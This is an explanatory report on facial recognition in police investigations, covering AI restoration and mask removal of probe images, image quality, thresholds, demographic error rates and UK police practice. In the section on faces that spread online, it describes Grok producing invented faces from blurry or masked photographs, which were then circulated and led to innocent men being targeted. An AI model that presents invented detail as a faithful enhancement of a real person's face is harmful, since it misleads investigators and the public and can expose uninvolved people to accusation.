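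Editing can help many searches and still lower overall accuracy. With FaceNet, rotation followed by CodeFormer corrected 42.1% of the line-ups the program had got wrong, but caused errors in 21.5% of the much larger number it had got right. At these rates, editing every photograph would raise accuracy only if the program started with fewer than about 66% of line-ups correct. An operator would therefore do better to leave a usable photograph unedited, though editing is less risky when the original is unlikely to produce a correct match.

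Norman and Farid tried to keep the gains from restoration without spoiling line-ups that were already correct. They trained another program to predict which ArcFace line-ups would fail, and restored only the ones it flagged. They report that accuracy rose to 92.8%, but their counts point to a smaller gain. The program flagged 3,470 of the 48,965 cases in a test set. Restoration corrected 221 of those and spoiled 31, a net improvement of 0.4 percentage points. A rise from 89.5% to 92.8% is about what would result from restoring every failed line-up and no others, which would require knowing the answers in advance.

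Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) reported a much more favourable result in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*. Three of the five co-authors work for Dubai Police, which funded the study. The researchers took two photographs each of 3,000 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs, and damaged one of each pair in seven ways. They restored the damaged picture with Flux.1 Kontext, an image-editing model adapted for faces, using an instruction that included the words "preserve facial identity". ArcFace then compared it with the other photograph. The share of correct matches rose from 29.1% without restoration to 84.5% with it. For blurred pictures it rose from 4.8% to 90.5%, and for repeatedly and heavily compressed pictures from 4.8% to 52.4%.

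The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Ugail and colleagues began with pictures that ArcFace mostly failed to match, so restoration could do little harm, while Norman and Farid began with pictures it mostly matched. Investigators usually turn to restoration after the original has failed to match, a situation closer to the Dubai test.

But there are reasons to doubt that police would see gains of 55 points. Ugail and colleagues applied one type of artificial damage at a time, and they note that real footage usually combines several. The people in their collection are mostly public figures, whose faces may have been in the restoration model's training data. The breakdown by type of damage also looks odd because every percentage in it is a multiple of 1/21 (4.8% is 1/21 and 90.5% is 19/21), which would fit 21 faces per type much better than 3,000. Ugail and colleagues do not explain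 this pattern, and the separate figures deserve little weight until somebody repeats the test.

NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), however, gives one example in which editing made an image look better but made the search result worse. A search with the original CCTV image returned the right person's mugshot with a low score. After an AI tool enlarged and sharpened the image, the right person no longer appeared on the candidate list. The tool had changed the apparent shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes. One example cannot show how often this happens.

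### Faces that spread online

After a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025, the FBI published two blurry photographs of a person of interest. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to sharpen them. Fact-checkers at PolitiFact found that Grok had created images of a different person. It had also changed the flag on the man's shirt, and one version looked like the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The German broadcaster DW pointed out a wristwatch that was not in the original. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, shared one of the images and described it as a "much clearer image of the suspect", according to FOX 13's *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*.

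In January 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and social media users asked Grok to remove the agent's mask. The invented face spread with the name Steve Grove. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, traced a real Steven Grove who resembled the face. He owns a gun shop in Missouri and said he had never been to Minnesota. Angry strangers attacked his Facebook page, and Meta removed his personal account. Another Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, also became a target, though neither man had anything to do with the shooting.

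It is uncertain how much the image contributed. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reported that the name's origin was unclear. Somebody may have recognised the gun-shop owner in the invented face, or the name may have come first and the resemblance made it convincing. The reports on the two cases do not describe a facial recognition search. They show how readily people, including a sheriff's office, accept such pictures, but not how often police search with them. According to the NIST document, no known research covers how widely investigators use generative AI with facial recognition.

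The Minneapolis case led Cooper and Farid to test AI mask removal, a modern version of painting in a missing chin, in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026). They removed the lower half of 400 faces, asked AI tools to complete them, and used ArcFace to score each result's similarity to the original photograph. Two ordinary photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of different people scored 0.04. Faces completed by Gemini averaged 0.52, Grok's 0.51 and ChatGPT's 0.34. These scores may overstate how well the tools perform, because the upper half of each face came from the same photograph used for comparison.

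Cooper and Farid therefore repeated the test with ChatGPT and Gemini on photographs of 91 US senators in real masks and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. They set thresholds based on how often unedited photographs of different people would match.

| Chance that two different people match, unedited photographs | "Unmasked" senators who fail to match their own portrait |
|---|---|
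| 1 in 100 | 8.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% |

The threshold in the top row lets through one stranger in 100, so it would return about 16,000 people from a gallery of 1.6 million. The strictest setting would let through only one or two strangers from that gallery, but at that setting the edited photographs of more than half of the senators no longer matched them. Ordinary pairs of photographs of the same person failed to match about 0.005% of the time at the same setting.

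The result also depended on chance. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times from the same photograph, and the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. The strictest threshold is about 0.42, calculated from the averages they report, so the same senator would pass on some attempts and fail on others. An operator could run the tool until a version produced a match.

### The error rate these tests leave out

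These experiments all measure how often an edited picture matches the right person, but none measures the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for edited pictures. Norman and Farid's line-ups always included the right person. Ugail and colleagues report that 98.1% of matches after restoration were correct, but they describe only comparisons between two photographs of the same person, which could not have produced a wrong match. Cooper and Farid set their thresholds on unedited photographs of different people and did not test how often an invented face matches a stranger.

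Editing a photograph before the search may make it more likely to match an innocent person in the gallery. A very poor photograph often scores low against every face there, so a search with a score threshold may return no candidates. Restoration replaces it with a sharp, complete face, which may closely resemble a stranger's. The NIST document warns of such "high scoring imposters". A tool that doubled the hit rate might still not be worth using if it also made strangers match ten times as often, and the published experiments cannot rule that out.

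The effect of editing on false matches would not be hard to measure. A tester could take poor pictures of people who are not in the gallery, search with each picture before and after restoration at the same threshold, and count how often each version returns a match. The same experiment would work for pictures edited by pasting in eyes or rotating the head.

A small trial in *IdentiFace* (2026), which presents a system for generating suspects' faces, suggests what such errors might look like. Researchers reduced photographs of seven volunteers to noisy images of 24 by 24 pixels, then generated faces and searched with them repeatedly for up to 20 minutes per person. The search failed for two of the volunteers, and in each case the same wrong face repeatedly ranked first. A detective might take this consistency as confirmation, though the tool may only be repeating the same mistake.

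As a safeguard, both the ASTM standard and the NIST document require reviewers to judge any candidate against the original picture, never the edited one. The original lets a reviewer catch some mistakes that a sketch would hide. But if the edit added a chin that the original doesn't show, the reviewer can compare only the rest of the face, even though the added chin may have put the candidate at the top of the list.

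## How much accuracy is lost on poor footage?

Detectives usually edit a photograph because the original is poor. Searching with the original adds nothing false to the face, but it gives the software less of the suspect's face to compare. The loss of accuracy depends on what is wrong with the picture, which software the police use and whether the system applies a threshold.

### What each fault removes

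Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which the software should work. His slides, *Face Recognition* (2026), list head angle, light, expression, resolution, blur and compression among these conditions. One slide gives the limits for the head as about five degrees of turning or nodding and eight degrees of sideways tilt, and a camera on a shop ceiling rarely captures a face within those limits.

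If a person moves sideways while the shutter is open, blur makes each pixel an average of several neighbouring points along a horizontal line across the face. Suppose a dark line one pixel wide, with a value of 50, crosses skin with a value of 200. Averaging over five pixels turns the line into a faint smear with a value of 170. Thin details such as the edge of an eyelid therefore disappear first, while the outline of the head remains visible.

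At low resolution, the camera doesn't record fine detail. In a face 24 pixels wide, an eye is about five pixels wide. Many recognition programs enlarge such a face to a fixed size, often 112 by 112 pixels, before they compute the template. Enlarging the face produces the number of pixels the program requires but adds no information about the eye.

A side view hides part of the face and compresses the rest. When a head turns by 60 degrees, a distance across the front of the face looks half as wide. Cameras mounted high up add a second rotation because they view the head from above.

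In poor light, a camera records few differences in brightness, and random noise can hide those it does record. Too much light also destroys information. Pixel values usually stop at 255, so if extra light adds 50 to two patches of a cheek with values of 210 and 240, both become 255. Darkening the picture afterward can't restore the shading that showed the cheek's shape.

Compression makes files smaller by discarding fine detail, typically working in small square blocks. Heavy compression can turn skin texture into flat patches and leave false edges where the blocks meet. Security footage often has several of these faults at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one reduces accuracy.

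### An experiment with generated faces

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested the faults one at a time. They needed thousands of faces at many levels of damage, so they used a program called StyleGAN3 to generate 50,000 realistic pictures of people who do not exist. A second program, FairFace, labeled the faces by apparent race, sex and age. After the researchers removed children and images that caused errors, 44,438 faces remained.

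For each round, the researchers drew a gallery of 167 faces, with a mix of races and sexes close to that of the US population. They then searched it with 167 probe images, of which 83 showed somebody in the gallery and 84 did not. They varied the contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution of the probes in steps, with the lowest resolution at 1% of the original scale. They used DeepFace, a free package, with the ArcFace recognition model. The software returned every gallery face that passed the threshold its developers recommend. The researchers repeated the procedure 256 times with new draws.

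False negatives became more common as the images got worse. Blur and low resolution increased them most, while brightness and contrast had a smaller effect. False positives peaked near the original image quality and mostly fell as the images got worse, although low contrast or high brightness could still produce many of them. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest false negative rate.

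The threshold explains why false positives could fall. Two strangers with similar faces may score just above it when both pictures are sharp. Blurring one picture lowers most of its scores, including those with strangers, so fewer strangers pass. Cuellar and colleagues describe the damage as "a kind of natural filter". They also point out that false matches are most likely with clear pictures, when investigators have the least reason to doubt the result. At one point in their discussion they write that both kinds of error increase with damage, but this contradicts their own results for false positives.

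### Why a twentieth is less reassuring than it sounds

Those two rates appear to measure different things. Cuellar and colleagues count correct non-matches even in searches for people who are in the gallery, which makes sense only if they count each pair of faces separately. Their false positive rate would then be the chance that a single comparison with a stranger produces a false match. A search of their gallery makes 167 comparisons, but only one of them can produce a false negative.

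Suppose the highest false negative rate were 20% and the highest false positive rate 1%. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that a search for an absent person returned at least one wrong face would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁶⁷ ≈ 81%

These rates are invented, and real comparisons with the same probe are not independent. But the calculation shows that false positives can be twenty times rarer per comparison and still be the more common error per search.

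The same problem affects the researchers' claim that facial recognition stays more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even in the worst conditions they tested. They compare a false positive rate of 0.1% for fingerprint examiners with 0.0001% for facial recognition. The facial recognition figure comes from a NIST test of one-to-one matching with good photographs, so it cannot support a claim about large searches with poor photographs.

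The experiment also made the right person easier to find than in a police search. Each generated person has only one picture, so the probe in a mated search was an altered copy of the gallery image, with the same expression, hairstyle and age. Police may have to match CCTV footage of a suspect to a ten-year-old mugshot. Cuellar and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on performance because they forced the software to process images in which it could not detect a face. This does make the results worse, but using copied images makes them better, and we can't tell from the experiment which effect is larger.

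They also tested only one recognition model, with one fault at a time, and say future work should combine faults. A blurred, dark side view may be much harder to match than the separate results suggest, because each fault can remove the features the others left.

### Differences by race and sex

False positives, where the software confuses someone with another person, tended to be more common for Black people, especially Black women, and were often least common for white men. These differences shrank as image quality fell. False negatives, where the software fails to recognize someone, were generally most common for Asian and Black women, and those differences grew as image quality fell.

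The generated faces could explain part of this. Only 5% of the usable faces were labeled "Black", and the generator was trained on Flickr photographs, which had their own imbalances. If it produced less varied Black faces, they would resemble one another more than real people do, and that alone would raise false positives. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that a generator may produce a narrow range of faces.

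Evidence from real photographs supports the general pattern. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) cites NIST's finding that false positive rates can differ between demographic groups by a factor of 10 or even 100, far more than miss rates do. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) used photographs from MORPH, a research collection of about 127,000 images of 26,400 people. On clear pictures, the scores of right and wrong candidates were furthest apart for African-American men and closest together for African-American women. With heavy blur or very low resolution, results differed much more between men and women than between African-American and Caucasian people.

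### Do false matches still fall without a threshold?

Bhatta and colleagues also tested what happens when a system simply returns the most similar face, which is closer to how many police searches work. They used three recognition models, including ArcFace. Each person's newest photograph was the probe, and the older ones went into the gallery. For every probe, they compared the best score among photographs of the same person with the best score among photographs of anyone else. If the second was higher, the wrong person ranked first, and they counted a false positive.

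On clear photographs this rarely happened. But as they added blur or reduced the resolution, all three models reached a point where matching "breaks" and the number of false positives rose sharply. This is the opposite of what Cuellar and colleagues found, though the two results are compatible. Invented scores for one suspect show how, with a threshold of 0.50:

| Invented example | Score of the right person | Score of the closest stranger | Returned with the threshold | Ranked first without it |
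|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | Both | The right person |
| Blurred probe | 0.30 | 0.33 | Nobody | The stranger |

With the threshold, only the sharp probe produces the false match. Without it, the right person ranks first for the sharp probe, but a stranger ranks first for the blurred one. Blur lowered both people's scores, but it lowered the right person's much more because the stranger had less genuine similarity to lose. The reassuring result, that the blurred probe produced no false match, therefore applies only to systems that are allowed to return an empty list.

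King (2023), one of Bhatta's co-authors, searched for his own face in the MORPH collection, which does not include him. The system had no threshold, so it still returned ten candidates. Their scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.37, on a scale where a score above 0.7 indicates a likely match. An operator who saw only the ranked faces would not know that all ten were weak matches. King suggested that police may need to reject poor probe images in searches for minor crimes to prevent wrongful arrests.

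Even a threshold may not protect against the worst images. Grother gives an example of a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that received a high score against a different person, and warns operators to keep such images away from the software. This is probably because developers train the models mainly on more detailed faces, so the template of a tiny face may reflect the coarse pixels as much as the person. Grother also reports that false matches and misses both increase as the head turns, whereas Cuellar and colleagues found comparatively few false positives for turned heads. How much image damage protects against false matches therefore varies with the fault and the software, and an agency cannot assume that its own system offers this protection.

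### Results on surveillance video

A picture with one artificial fault is easy to control but differs from real footage. Kim and colleagues list low-quality images among the field's remaining challenges, but software now handles video much better than it did ten years ago. In 2024 NIST repeated a 2015 video test with 31 algorithms from 11 developers. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the lowest miss rates from the two years. NIST set the threshold for each type of footage so that the software raised a fixed number of false alerts.

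| Footage | People in the gallery | Length of footage | False alerts allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 minutes | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 48 minutes | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 hours | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 hours | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 hours | 10 | 35% | 5% |
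| Video journalism | 935 | 12 hours | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The rows are hard to compare because their allowances for false alerts differ so much, but the improvement within each row is clear. On the concourse, the best software missed one person in 20 instead of one in three. It did worst on video journalism, despite a small gallery and a generous allowance for false alerts. Hom and colleagues explain that the celebrities in these videos often face away from the camera and that their gallery pictures are uncontrolled too.

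In this test, the software received whole video clips, so it could pick the most recognisable frames or combine several. A detective who exports one still from the same clip gives the software only a single view, and perhaps not the best one. The low miss rates in the table therefore do not apply to searches with one frame.

The galleries were also small by police standards. Gallery size made little difference in NIST's mugshot tests, probably because the right person scores far above any stranger when the photograph is good. With a poor frame that gap is smaller, and each added face is more likely to match or beat the right person's score, so the software would probably do worse on the same footage with a gallery of millions.

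In a separate part of the test, which used cooperative subjects and long-lens cameras, the software could recognise faces at 300 metres even through strong air turbulence, but accuracy dropped considerably at 650 metres and beyond.

Grother tested ten of the latest algorithms by adding a personal portrait from 2004 to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching for it with other photographs of the same face. The portrait ranked first with a high score even when the search photograph was a full profile view from 2014 or a picture in shadow. Three harder photographs gave worse results. With one, the portrait did not appear in the top 50; with another, only one algorithm found it, at rank 15; and with the third, it ranked first but with a weak score. One person's photographs cannot establish an error rate, but they show that a picture far outside the recommended conditions may still work.

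This applies only to an agency with recent software. Grother also compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match, while two from 2014 failed. Grother lists using old algorithms as a separate risk.

### Searches by Police Scotland

Real police searches produce far fewer matches than any of these tests. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) found evidence of 57 positive matches (1.49%) from the 3,813 facial searches Police Scotland ran on the Police National Database between April 2023 and March 2024. The review's better-known figure of about 2% also includes 193 searches of a separate database of child abuse images, for a total of 81 matches in 4,006 searches.

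It would be wrong to read this as a miss rate of 98%. If false matches are rare, the share of searches that produce a match is roughly:

match rate = share of suspects in the gallery × share of those whom the search finds

If half of the suspects had photographs in the database, a match rate of 1.49% would mean that the searches found only 3% of those suspects. If the searches found 60% of the suspects in the database, only about 2.5% of all suspects were in it. The review does not report what share of suspects were in the database or what share of those the searches found. Police Scotland removes photographs of people who were arrested but not convicted, unless they have other convictions, so some suspects with an earlier arrest will be missing.

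The count of 57 matches is also uncertain. Police Scotland received monthly reports on the number of searches but did not track how many produced a match, whether the matches were correct or what happened afterwards. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner recommended collecting this information.

Poor images probably explain part of the low match rate, and some of them were in the gallery. The reviewers found that a number of Scottish custody photographs had low resolution. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of those taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for facial recognition. A bad gallery photograph weakens every later search for that person, even when the probe image is sharp. This part of the problem is comparatively easy to fix, because police can control the light and distance in a custody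 suite, which they can't do with a street camera. The Commissioner advised Police Scotland to improve its custody photographs before joining a planned new national matching service.

Operators may also have lowered the quality of the probes. The reviewers noticed that operators extensively used a "snip tool" where a dedicated tool for probe images would have been better. A snip tool normally copies what is on the screen, so if the video player has shrunk the picture, the copy has fewer pixels than the original frame. The database also limits files to 500 kilobytes, which may force operators to compress or shrink large photographs.

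In one of the successful searches, police were looking for a man who had sexually assaulted a tourist in Glasgow and later sent her offensive messages. They searched with the profile picture from his messaging account and found a custody photograph from 27 years earlier. People tend to choose profile pictures that show their faces well, which can make up for a very old gallery photograph. The review includes this case to show the value of the technology, so it is not typical of the other 3,812 searches.

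### Can software recognise a hopeless image?

Developers offer software meant to identify pictures that are too poor to search with. It scores each image, often from 0 to 100, based on features such as sharpness, light and the angle of the head. An agency can then set a minimum score and refuse to search with images that fall below it.

To test such software, NIST takes pairs of photographs of the same person, discards those with the lowest quality scores and checks how many of the remaining pairs the recognition software fails to match. A small worked example from NIST has eight pairs:

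| Quality score | Match score | Did the software match the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 94 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 74 | 0.60 | No |
| 68 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 57 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 32 | 0.72 | No |
| 29 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 27 | 0.57 | No |

The software fails on three of the eight pairs. If the quality scores were perfect, those three would rank lowest, and discarding them would remove every failure. With the actual scores, discarding the lowest three still leaves one failure among the other five. To remove it, an agency would have to discard six of the eight pairs, including three that the software had matched correctly.

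Real products have the same difficulty. One test in NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* starts with border photographs on which accurate recognition programs fail 1% of the time. If quality scores were perfect, discarding the worst-scoring 1% would remove every failure, but some images that fail get good scores. Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST*, a vendor's page about the August 2025 results, says that its product did best when NIST discarded 5% of the images, leaving a failure rate of 0.30%. Out of 1,000 photographs, that means discarding 50 to remove about seven of the ten failures, along with about 43 photographs that would have matched. Quality software is improving only gradually, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions*, and some of the best products in NIST's test were several years old.

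The US Department of Homeland Security got an even less favourable result when it tested OFIQ, a free quality tool that implements an international standard, with 16 commercial recognition systems. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* reports that the systems were highly accurate on faces OFIQ had rated very poor, and that filtering out low scores "did not substantially reduce error rates". *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) cites tests by NIST, Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency with similar results.

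One reason is that recognition software has improved faster than the standards for picture quality. NIST's quality test uses the full frontal view of a passport photograph as its reference. A profile view scores poorly on that test, yet recent software matched Grother's profile photograph to a portrait among 12 million others. The score describes the picture accurately but wrongly predicts how the software will perform on it.

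A quality score for the probe also doesn't measure the quality of the photograph it is compared with. In *When High-Quality Face Images Match Poorly*, Beveridge, Phillips and colleagues questioned the assumption that quality belongs to a single image rather than to a pair. A sharp probe may fail to match because the mugshot is decades old or, as in Scotland, has too few pixels.

Quality checks could still be useful to police despite these findings. The Homeland Security and NIST tests used travel and border photographs, which are mostly far better than CCTV frames, and NIST found that quality software works best at detecting the least recognisable images. A check might therefore flag a face of 32 by 24 pixels even if it cannot rank ordinary photographs reliably. But NIST tested only whether a low score predicts a failure to match the right person, not whether it predicts a match with the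 wrong one, which matters more to an innocent person in the gallery.

The Homeland Security researchers also suggested using quality scores to choose between several pictures of the same person. A minute of footage gives an operator hundreds of frames. Even if a score is too crude for deciding whether the police should search at all, it may still help the operator find a better frame.

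## How do thresholds, long candidate lists and repeated searches change the error rate?

Besides the image, search results depend on how the threshold and the maximum length of the candidate list are set, and on whether the operator accepts the first result or searches again. British police forces do not all make these choices in the same way. With live facial recognition, for example, they can lower the threshold below the recommended value, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

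### What a lower threshold gains and costs

A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false matches, because the scores of correct and wrong pairs overlap. How worthwhile lowering it is depends on the current threshold.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off for Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software that British forces use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory took the same 401 volunteers from its live facial recognition test and put one custody-style photograph of each into a gallery of about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, divided evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It then ran 3,513 mated searches with the volunteers' other photographs and 3,914 non-mated searches, for which it left the volunteer's own photograph out of the gallery.

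The last two columns below apply the measured rates to an invented caseload of 1,000 searches, half of them mated.

| Threshold | FNIR | FPIR | Right person returned, 500 mated searches | Somebody returned, 500 non-mated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 460 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 487 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 495 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 498 | 66 |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 499 | 163 |

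Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 35 more suspects in this caseload and produces 14 more false results, a trade-off many detectives would accept. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds only four more suspects and produces 149 more false results.

The usual argument for a low threshold is that a reviewer can reject a wrong candidate but can't recover a suspect the software left out. That is true, and in a murder inquiry four more suspects might justify a lot of extra checking. But the argument depends on reviewers rejecting nearly all the wrong candidates, and a lower threshold gives them more to reject.

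### Lists that are never empty

Without a threshold, the software only ranks the gallery and always fills the list. If the suspect is not in the gallery, a list of 200 contains 200 wrong faces.

The laboratory also ran its mated searches this way, with 200 candidates each. The right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two, and the software could not process the remaining photograph. Across all the searches, places 3 to 200 held almost 700,000 faces, and none was the right one, so on clear photographs a list of two would have found the right person as often as a list of 200.

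A long list is more useful when the picture is poor and the right person ranks lower, as with the photograph that one algorithm matched to Patrick Grother's portrait only at rank 15. But in these searches the scores are the least informative about who is in the gallery, so the identification depends mostly on the reviewer's judgement, which a longer list may make worse.

An agency can combine a threshold with a maximum list length. The British system evidently does something like this, since some of its searches return nobody. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, cites police inspectors' figures for the year to March 2026. British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match, whether right or wrong.

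### Who appears on the list by mistake?

In a search of this kind, the person harmed by a false positive is somebody in the gallery, who may never have been near the crime. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. The laboratory's false positive rates differed greatly between groups:

| Person in the probe image | FPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.75 | FPIR at 0.70 |
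|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

Age mattered too. At 0.80 the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

News reports said that the software wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women, which is the ratio at a threshold of 0.80. The laboratory ran only about 800 non-mated searches with photographs of white women, so their false positive rate of 0.1% represents about one false positive, and a second would have halved the ratio. But the difference between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.70, the ratio between Black and white women falls to about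 five while the gap grows to 57 percentage points, so lowering the threshold can make the software look fairer by the ratio of error rates but much less fair by the difference between them.

Error rates still differed between groups at a high threshold. At 0.90, the software produced no false positives in any group, but among people who were in the gallery, it missed 13% of Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. Missing a suspect does not put an innocent person under suspicion.

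The overall rates also depend on whom the police search for. The test used roughly equal numbers from each group, but most people arrested in England and Wales are white men. When the laboratory reweighted its results to match arrest figures, the chance that a non-mated search at 0.70 returned anybody fell from 34% to 13%.

### How British police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings of bias in September 2024, but its report did not become public until December 2025. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstructed what happened from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy across British forces. The council first ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads,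 and the council reversed the decision the following month.

The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14% with the higher threshold. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. It was abandoned on the grounds that it "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces had complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit".

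The council's figures combine correct and false leads, so they can't show how much effectiveness the police lost. If police pictures were as good as the laboratory's and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, the laboratory's results imply that the software would still have found at least 92% of the suspects who were in the database. Since only 14% of searches returned anybody, no more than about 15% of the suspects could have been in it. The higher threshold would therefore have lost a correct match in at most little more than 1% of searches, and nearly all the leads that disappeared would have been false.

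If many of those leads were correct, police pictures must score much lower than the laboratory's. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives a hit rate of over 99% for the setting police use, but that rate would then not apply to police searches. It is therefore hard to see how the police could defend both the lower threshold and the 99% figure, though they could defend either one alone.

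Police Scotland's low match rate suggests that false leads were common. It searched the same database 3,813 times, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found 57 positive matches. If 56% of the searches returned a potential match, about 2,100 did, and the 57 positive matches are less than 3% of that number. Police Scotland may not be typical, though, and better records might have shown a higher share.

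The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. It may be about 0.80 or lower, because only those thresholds reach the 99% in the laboratory's results. At 0.80 the false positive rate was 2.7%, and it rises quickly at lower thresholds. The rate in actual use is probably higher at the same threshold, because the national database has about 100 times as many images as the test gallery.

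The Home Office again pointed to review by trained officers. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match. Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner at the data protection regulator (ICO), called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The government now plans an oversight body with powers to enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

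### Were the test images like police images?

The National Physical Laboratory's photographs were 1,000 pixels wide and high, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Every face had to be in focus and fully visible, with open eyes, and photographers retook blurred phone pictures. The lighting and background did vary, and volunteers could choose their own pose for selfies, but the set contained nothing like a distant face from a shop's ceiling camera. The laboratory warned that scores change with image quality and that police might need to adjust the threshold accordingly.

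Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that police inspectors who examined the real system found users uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Even in the laboratory's clean set, a small face in the background caused a false match in a few photographs. The testers re-examined 28 pictures whose results looked wrong, using a tool for marking the eyes by hand.

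The same limitation applies to the software chosen to replace Cognitec's. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors on these photographs, for any group, at any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on its own scale. This is an improvement on Cognitec's software, which made errors at every threshold. But a perfect score means the test was too easy to show where the new software starts to fail. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. A threshold that is safe for sharp photographs may therefore not be safe for CCTV.

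### Searching again

An operator who gets no useful result can try again with a new crop, edit, frame or algorithm. Suppose the suspect is not in the gallery and each search has a probability *p* of returning somebody above the threshold. A single search correctly returns nobody with probability 1 − *p*. If *k* searches are independent, all of them return nobody with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false positive is:

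1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1% and ten searches, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With *p* = 2.7%, the rate the laboratory measured at a threshold of 0.80, it is about 24%.

Repeating a search until it returns a match has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. An agency could compensate by using a stricter threshold for each attempt. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1% over ten independent searches, each search would need a rate of about 0.1%. But this works only if someone counts the attempts, and when a case file contains only the successful search, it looks as though there was only one.

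In practice, repeated searches are not independent, because the suspect's face and the gallery stay the same. A stranger who almost passed the threshold the first time is likely to come close again. If the ten searches were nearly identical, the total risk would stay near 1%. False positives may also be concentrated among certain suspects. If one suspect in ten has a common-looking face with a 10% risk per search, and the others have no risk, the average is still 1% per search, but the total after ten searches is 6.5% instead of 9.6%.

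The formula also assumes that *p* stays constant, but an operator may raise *p* by restoring a blurred picture. The total risk can then exceed the 9.6% calculated from the first search.

Repeating a search can also find a suspect whom the first attempt missed. Using another frame is most likely to help, because it may show something new, such as the other side of the face. A new crop may correct an error in how the software located the face but adds no information about the person. Another algorithm processes the same pixels differently.

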